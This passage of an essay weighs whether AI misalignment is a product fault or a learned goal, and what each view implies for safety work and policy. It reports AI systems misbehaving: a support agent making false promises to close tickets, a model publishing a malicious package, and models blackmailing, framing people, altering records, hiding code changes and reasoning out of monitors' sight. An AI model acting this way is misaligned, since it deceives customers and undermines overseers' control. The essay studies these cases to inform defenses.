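The agent view would be false if every trained system failed these experiments, because it holds that some systems reach the same outcome by different means when circumstances change. But even if a system showed every sign of a learned goal, Johnson could still hold that only people act, so the two sides might still disagree. The surviving questions are therefore about whether misalignment is a distinct risk, not about whose actions the outputs are. The engineer confuses these two disputes by moving from "the company built it" to "the company can find the mistake and correct it".

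### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A more generous interpretation is that both sides are right because they are looking at the same thing in different ways. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *design stance*, we work through its program and assume that every part does its job. From the *physical stance*, we work from the condition of the machine and the laws of nature. This is impractical for predicting a whole game, but it is the right way to predict what the computer will do if it isn't plugged in. From the *intentional stance*, we predict the move that would best serve the goal of winning, given the information the computer has.

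Predictions from the design stance fail when a part breaks. Predictions from the intentional stance can also fail, because a chess program with a weakness may miss the best move. People use the intentional stance anyway because it is often the only practical one. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

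Dennett thought doubts about whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires were misplaced, because he claimed only that we can predict its moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A person can without contradiction take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

The artifact view is a poor match for the design stance, because the design stance is a method of prediction and the artifact view is not. Somebody could hold the artifact view about a machine whose behavior nobody can predict. The agent view fits the intentional stance fairly well, although its defenders want to say that their descriptions are correct as well as useful.

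The design stance may not require a designer. Dennett applied it to plants, as when a gardener predicts that heavy pruning will produce denser leaves. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish two versions of the design stance, one that also takes the intentional stance toward a designer and one that does not. The artifact view would need the version with a designer, because it attributes a machine's outputs to people.

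The two sides may also be describing different things. Johnson and Verdicchio count the people who build and run an AI system as part of it, whereas alignment researchers usually mean the trained network and the software around it. "The company misled its customers" and "the software steers toward closed tickets" can both be true, and the second can explain the first.

Dennett's stances help explain why misalignment is confusing. When a machine misbehaves, an engineer usually switches from the design stance to the physical stance and looks for the broken part. But if the support agent has learned to seek closed tickets, it has no broken part, and an engineer who expects it to solve problems, as intended, will predict its behavior wrongly. Predictions from the intentional stance are better if the engineer assumes the goal the agent learned rather than the one the company intended. Whether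 those predictions hold in new conditions is a matter of fact, whichever stance the engineer prefers.

### Formal tests for agents

Dennett left observers to judge for themselves when the intentional stance is worth taking. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned that judgment into a calculation. They compare the two kinds of description that Langosco and colleagues later used, a *device* that follows a fixed rule and an *agent* that pursues an objective. They give each kind of description a starting probability of ½ and update it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

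P(agent | behavior) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d).

*M*ₐ is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to what the system did, and *M*_d is the same probability for the device descriptions. Simpler descriptions can get more weight. In one version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

Three informal examples illustrate the idea. A falling stone is best described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is best described as an agent. Described as a device, it is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat falls between them, because the device description, "if it's cold, start heating", and the agent description,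 "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally simple.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, so the method might classify it as an agent. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

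*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" in AI systems on this criterion.

### A thermostat and a learned controller

Suppose two controllers are each meant to keep a room at 20 degrees Celsius. One is a thermostat, which switches on the heater whenever the room is colder than that. The other is a learned controller that can run the heater, open a vent or raise the blinds, and tracks how the temperature responds. On an ordinary winter day, both rooms stay at 20 degrees.

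Orseau and colleagues' method already distinguishes them. Suppose the thermostat's rule and its goal each take 10 bits to write down, and both predict its behavior perfectly. Then the probability that it is an agent is

2⁻¹⁰ / (2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹⁰) = 0.5.

For the learned controller, a rule that covers every combination of sun, wind and temperature might take 40 bits, while the goal takes 12. The probability is then

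2⁻¹² / (2⁻¹² + 2⁻⁴⁰) ≈ 0.999999996.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a similar reason in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. Saying that it is looking for food shows what those behaviors have in common, which a purely physical account probably wouldn't. A thermostat has only one mechanism, so describing it as wanting something doesn't connect different behaviors in this way.

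We can apply Kenton and colleagues' criterion using a change they suggest, which is to rewire the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls to 18 degrees, both controllers switch the heater on, and the room gets colder. The thermostat leaves the heater on, but the learned controller detects the drop, switches the heater off and raises the blinds to let in the sun. Only the learned controller has changed its policy, so only it is an agent by this criterion.

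A neural network trained to copy the thermostat, with weights that no longer change, would also leave the rewired heater on, so the difference isn't simply that one of them learned.

Kenton and colleagues add a qualification that bears directly on the artifact view. The thermostat's designers would have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does adapt and counts as an agent. Likewise, a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once its weights are fixed, but the training process is, because training with a heater that cools the room would produce a different policy. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

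This makes the artifact view nearly testable. The thermostat adjusts only if people redesign it, so it makes sense to say that the goal of a warm room is theirs. The learned controller, however, adjusts by itself. We can ask whether changing a system's behavior requires changing its design, its training or only the information it receives while running, instead of asking whose goal it is.

Language models are hard to classify. Their weights usually stay fixed while people use them, like those of the network that copied the thermostat. But a model can read about a change, or see the change's effects, and respond within the same task. Claude Mythos 5 occasionally searched for another route, which is some evidence of such adjustment. The honesty test on OpenAI's o3 is less clear evidence, because the researchers conveyed the grader's preferences through additional training.

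The formal criteria also leave some questions open that are only about words. Orseau and colleagues think it is very natural to describe AlphaGo's policy network as an agent, while Kenton and colleagues' criterion generally excludes a network with fixed weights. They could agree on how well the network plays, and that it wouldn't start trying to lose if the rules changed so that the loser won, and disagree only about whether to call it an "agent".

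Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables an analyst includes. Suppose the support agent seeks thank-you messages only because they help it close tickets. An analyst who recorded the messages but not the closed tickets could wrongly conclude that the messages were its objective. Still, if the engineer and the researcher agree on what to record and what to change, the experiment will give them both the same result.

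### Words that change what people do

A dispute about a word can be worth having even if both sides agree on the facts. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes two cooks who agree about how a chili tastes but disagree about whether to call it spicy. What they call it will affect whether anyone adds more spice. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which people promote different ways of using a word by using it.

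Their example of "torture" has higher stakes. In a debate about waterboarding, one speaker follows a United Nations definition that covers severe suffering inflicted to punish people or get information from them. The other follows a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. The two speakers may agree about exactly what interrogators do to prisoners, but their choice of definition could affect whether waterboarding continues.

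The words "agent" and "artifact" may also have practical effects, and Johnson and Verdicchio propose a reform of language for this reason. If the appliance company reports that "the agent misled a customer", readers may forget the managers who approved its release. Defenders of the agent view can object that a report of "a product fault, since corrected" may make readers complacent, so that nobody checks whether the software has found another way to close tickets.

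Both worries are predictions about readers, so researchers could test them. They could give two groups of managers incident reports that differ only in these words, then ask who should compensate the customer and how much more testing the software needs. If both groups gave the same answers, the choice of words would matter much less than either side thinks.

Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Even if everyone agreed to call the software an artifact, the appliance company and its customer could still disagree about whether the company should pay for a fault that nobody could have discovered. Plunkett and Sundell themselves allow that people often argue about a word because they already disagree about what to do.

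People can use different words for different purposes. The company can write "our product" when it apologizes to a customer, while its engineers write "learned goal" in their test plans. But the company would be wrong to treat the phrase "our product" as evidence that the fault is gone, or the phrase "learned goal" as a reason not to apologize.

The dispute is therefore only partly verbal. People who agree about how the support agent works and what it lacks are disagreeing only about words when they argue over whether it "really" acts. Whether its behavior will survive a new safeguard or a corrected reward is a factual question, and the answer may differ for another system. Who should pay for the harm, and which words belong in a law or an incident report, are practical questions. Facts about the software and the people who will read those documents can inform these decisions but can't settle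 them.

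## What does each view recommend for safety work?

Writers who lean toward one view tend to recommend different safety programs from writers who lean toward the other. An engineer who expects faults in the product will spend a safety budget differently from a researcher who expects wrong goals in the model. But neither view strictly requires a particular program, since someone could hold that an AI's outputs are its makers' acts and still fund research on learned goals.

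| | Leaning toward the artifact view | Leaning toward the agent view |
|---|---|---|
| **What counts as the fault** | A bad requirement, a careless release or a missing safeguard | A goal or tendency that training produced and nobody intended |
| **Where to look for it** | The company's records, the product's permissions, and the organizations that use it | The model's behavior in unfamiliar situations, and the activity inside its network |
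| **What to fix** | The specification, the product's scope and powers, and the defenses outside the model | The training, so that the model also acts well where nobody has tested it |
| **Who must act** | Managers, businesses that deploy AI, regulators, courts, and owners of whatever AI could damage | Mainly AI developers and the researchers who study their models, with governments checking them |
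| **What counts as evidence of safety** | A record of reliable use within set limits, under working monitors | Good behavior on tests kept out of training, with supporting evidence from inside the network |

Organizations can do much of what the artifact side recommends without any new science. Kroll and colleagues want companies to create senior posts for safety staff, reward habitual skeptics (whom they call "curmudgeons"), examine themselves after near misses, and keep records that trace each requirement to a person responsible for it. They write that it is even better to remove the hazard by design, as when the appliance company takes away the support agent's ability to close tickets.

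### Defenses outside the model

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for putting the main defenses "downstream" of the model, where its outputs could do harm. They start with misuse. A criminal planning a phishing attack might use AI to scan social media, choose targets and write convincing emails. No step is malicious in itself, and a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Giving the model the user's personal data would help it distinguish the two, but would also give it more access than it needs and create something new for attackers to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and training for employees. People developed these defenses against human criminals, and the defenses work the same way when AI writes the email.

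They expect the same defenses to protect against misaligned AI. This is plausible, but the argument about missing context doesn't apply to misalignment. A model often has no information showing that its user is a criminal, whereas an AI support agent that has just read a record with no repair order has all the context it needs to avoid promising a technician. Training the model may therefore be more effective against misalignment than against misuse.

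Downstream defenses had mixed results in the 2026 incidents. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 submitted, but 15 outside systems installed the malicious package it published.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to aim for resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They doubt that anyone can establish AI's risks well enough before deployment to rely on prevention. They divide resilience measures into four groups, and think three of them would help whatever happens with AI:

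- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building the capacity to respond, for example through research funding and technical expertise in government
- direct precautions such as early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group is more controversial. It includes releasing models openly, so that anyone can download and change them, and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would help if AI is a normal technology, but acknowledge that the same measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

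"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which would limit the number of organizations with powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on open models. It argues that if many products depend on a few models, one flaw can affect them all, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Someone who holds the agent view has reason to take this seriously, because a misaligned goal learned by a widely used model would be such a flaw. But restricting open models has an advantage too, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

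### How long outside controls will work

Alignment researchers mostly accept that outside defenses help today. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. The concern is that outside defenses depend on people recognizing misconduct. According to *Returning to ARC*, even researchers who are optimistic about monitoring expect it to break down once people can't recognize malicious behavior when it is pointed out to them. The essay adds that nobody knows when this will happen, and that different methods may well fail at about the same time.

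Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI also helps defenders, and that defenders can look inside the model. Recent developments only partly support the second point. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of networks, has turned toward immediate safety uses. Monitors that read what a model writes may be getting less effective, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team is therefore building monitors that inspect the network's activity directly. These monitors use the advantage Narayanan and Kapoor were counting on, but the team does not yet consider them reliable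 enough to be the main line of defense.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk with three people who co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In the essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both groups agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. They conclude that people should "treat every AI system as possibly misaligned" and give no system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

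The joint essay also supports several specific measures. Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. Developers should disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test models during and after training. Governments should have enough expertise to follow the industry and watch for any company rapidly improving its AI in secret.

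The two groups disagree about how long controls other than alignment will work. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but expect other controls to keep the effects of AI manageable. "AI 2027" agrees about weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it treats solving alignment before then as extremely important. The disagreement is therefore mostly about future systems, and it depends on how soon they arrive. Both groups were too cautious about the pace of progress in at least one respect. Their joint essay in Asterisk predicted that AI would still not be discovering new science independently in early 2029, but a model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry the year after the essay was published.

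### Whether fixing known cases is enough

If misbehavior is a collection of separate faults, training a model on the cases that tests uncover should gradually remove it. But if it comes from a more general tendency, the model may learn to pass those tests and still misbehave elsewhere.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting the behavior that had led Anthropic's models to blackmail a fictional executive. The researchers first measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three kinds of test, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it further on different sets of examples, measuring the size of each set in tokens (words or pieces of words).

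| Added training | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The model behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more discussion of ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

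The examples in the second row all showed the model refusing to do wrong in situations much like the test, but they made only a small difference. Examples that explained the refusal worked much better. The advice examples were the most efficient, matching the results of the larger set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. They were also the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

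The most important comparison used a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment on this audit, while the model trained to give advice did better than the others on the audit's overall measure of misconduct. Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them, though the two models also differed in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

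Both sides can find support in these results. The researchers traced the original blackmail largely to Anthropic's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did not show the model how to behave when it could use tools. An engineer would recognize this poor coverage as a familiar kind of design error. But the best remedy was to train the model on examples of good advice in a chat, rather than on the missing cases. Those examples changed what the model did when it was acting alone, which is easier to explain if training changed a general tendency.

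The result doesn't show that the model had a learned goal, and the effect depended on more than discussing ethics. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the advice, then rewrote each piece to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no added training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

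OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for a similar method. The researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before the final stages of training. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and computer tasks, the kind of document used in training made no substantial difference. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

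Some targeted repairs help with more than the failure they were designed to fix. Anthropic had AI agents search for ways to correct ten known alignment failures. The best method they found against deception also made the model safer in a separate audit that used long conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Developers have to check each repair with a test that wasn't used to design it.

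Developers also have to keep looking for new failures. After scores on the original blackmail tests improved, Anthropic tested models in other simulated workplaces and found some altering records and hiding a code change. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. To prevent that, developers would have to correct the rewards, as the artifact view would recommend.

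### How official documents combine the views

Official documents on AI risk tend to use the language of both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists misalignment under malfunctions, which suggests a faulty product. The 2025 edition, which Barrett and colleagues quote, defines loss of control scenarios as ones where AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control" with no clear way to regain it. It distinguishes active loss of control, in which the AI undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully supervising it. The agent view is most useful for active loss of control, while passive loss of control could happen with a system that has no goals.

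The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, combines the views in its definition of loss of control. It defines this as the risk that humans lose the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Defenders of the artifact view can accept this description because it refers only to what people can do. But the code also lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment, deception, power-seeking and "resistance to goal modification". The last of these makes sense only if a model can have something worth calling a goal.

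To a system safety engineer, "loss of control" means something much broader. Barrett and colleagues use an approach in which control is lost whenever a system goes outside its safety limits. The appliance company's agent would cause a loss of control by closing one ticket while a customer's cooker still leaked gas, even if the managers could switch the agent off at any time. A regulator and an engineer could therefore agree that a company must prevent loss of control but have very different events in mind.

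Mixing the two vocabularies does little harm if the document also states what a company has to do. A regulator can require a developer to test whether a model interferes with its own shutdown without deciding whether the model wants to keep running. The classification matters more when it determines who does the work. If a company treats misalignment as another malfunction and sends it to the software faults team, that team may correct the reported case, rerun the same test and mark the problem as resolved.

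### The cost of being wrong

Suppose the appliance company's agent has again promised a technician whom nobody sent. The company can correct only the fault it has found, or it can also pay $20,000 to investigate whether the agent has a learned goal of closing tickets. If the agent has that goal and the company misses it, a second round of false promises will cost $200,000.

Assume that the investigation would find the goal and prevent the second round. If *p* is the probability that the agent has the goal, the investigation is worth its cost when

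*p* × $200,000 > $20,000,

or when *p* is more than 10 percent. If the second round would cost only $25,000, *p* would have to be more than 80 percent. So the company may have good reason to investigate a learned goal that it thinks unlikely, and to ignore a likely one in a product that can do little harm.

Treating a learned goal as an ordinary bug is also risky because each repair can remove a warning sign. The company corrects the promises it knows about, the agent's test scores improve, and the company gives it more power as a result, so the eventual failure is larger than the first.

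The opposite mistake, blaming the model for a fault elsewhere, is also harmful. If the booking system dropped the repair order, researchers could spend months studying the agent's network while customers kept waiting. The company might retrain a sound model or withdraw a useful product. Its managers could also use talk of a mysterious AI goal to distract from their own failure to check the bookings.

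For society as a whole, this mistake could lead to policies that concentrate AI in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such policies would reduce competition and give only those companies' researchers the access they need to study safety. They also object to applying the appliance company's kind of calculation to catastrophic AI risk. The company can estimate its costs from past complaints, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate *p*, and experts' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a fair objection to precise figures, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero.

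### Measures worth taking on either view

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Several measures meet this standard whether a system has a bug or a learned goal.

Companies can give an AI system only the access its task requires and have it monitored by someone with the authority to stop it. This limits the damage from both a dropped database entry and a persistent search for loopholes. They can also keep some tests out of training and run them after every repair. An engineer would do this anyway to check that a repair works under new conditions, and the same tests can reveal a goal that the repair left in place.

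When something goes wrong, developers should preserve the full record of the model's inputs and actions. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the 2026 incidents after replaying such records with changed information. Without them, it might still blame the test set-up alone. Incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protections would also help people outside a company find a careless manager or a misaligned model.

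Narayanan and Kapoor also support alignment research, although they expect other controls to contribute most to safety. Defenders of either view can support holding back a system if nobody can check it well enough for its intended use.

It is much harder to agree on whether to release powerful models openly, restrict who may build them, or slow the development of more capable ones across the industry. A misaligned model that is released openly might be impossible to recall, but restrictions could make everyone depend on a few companies' models and on those companies' judgment about whether the models are safe.
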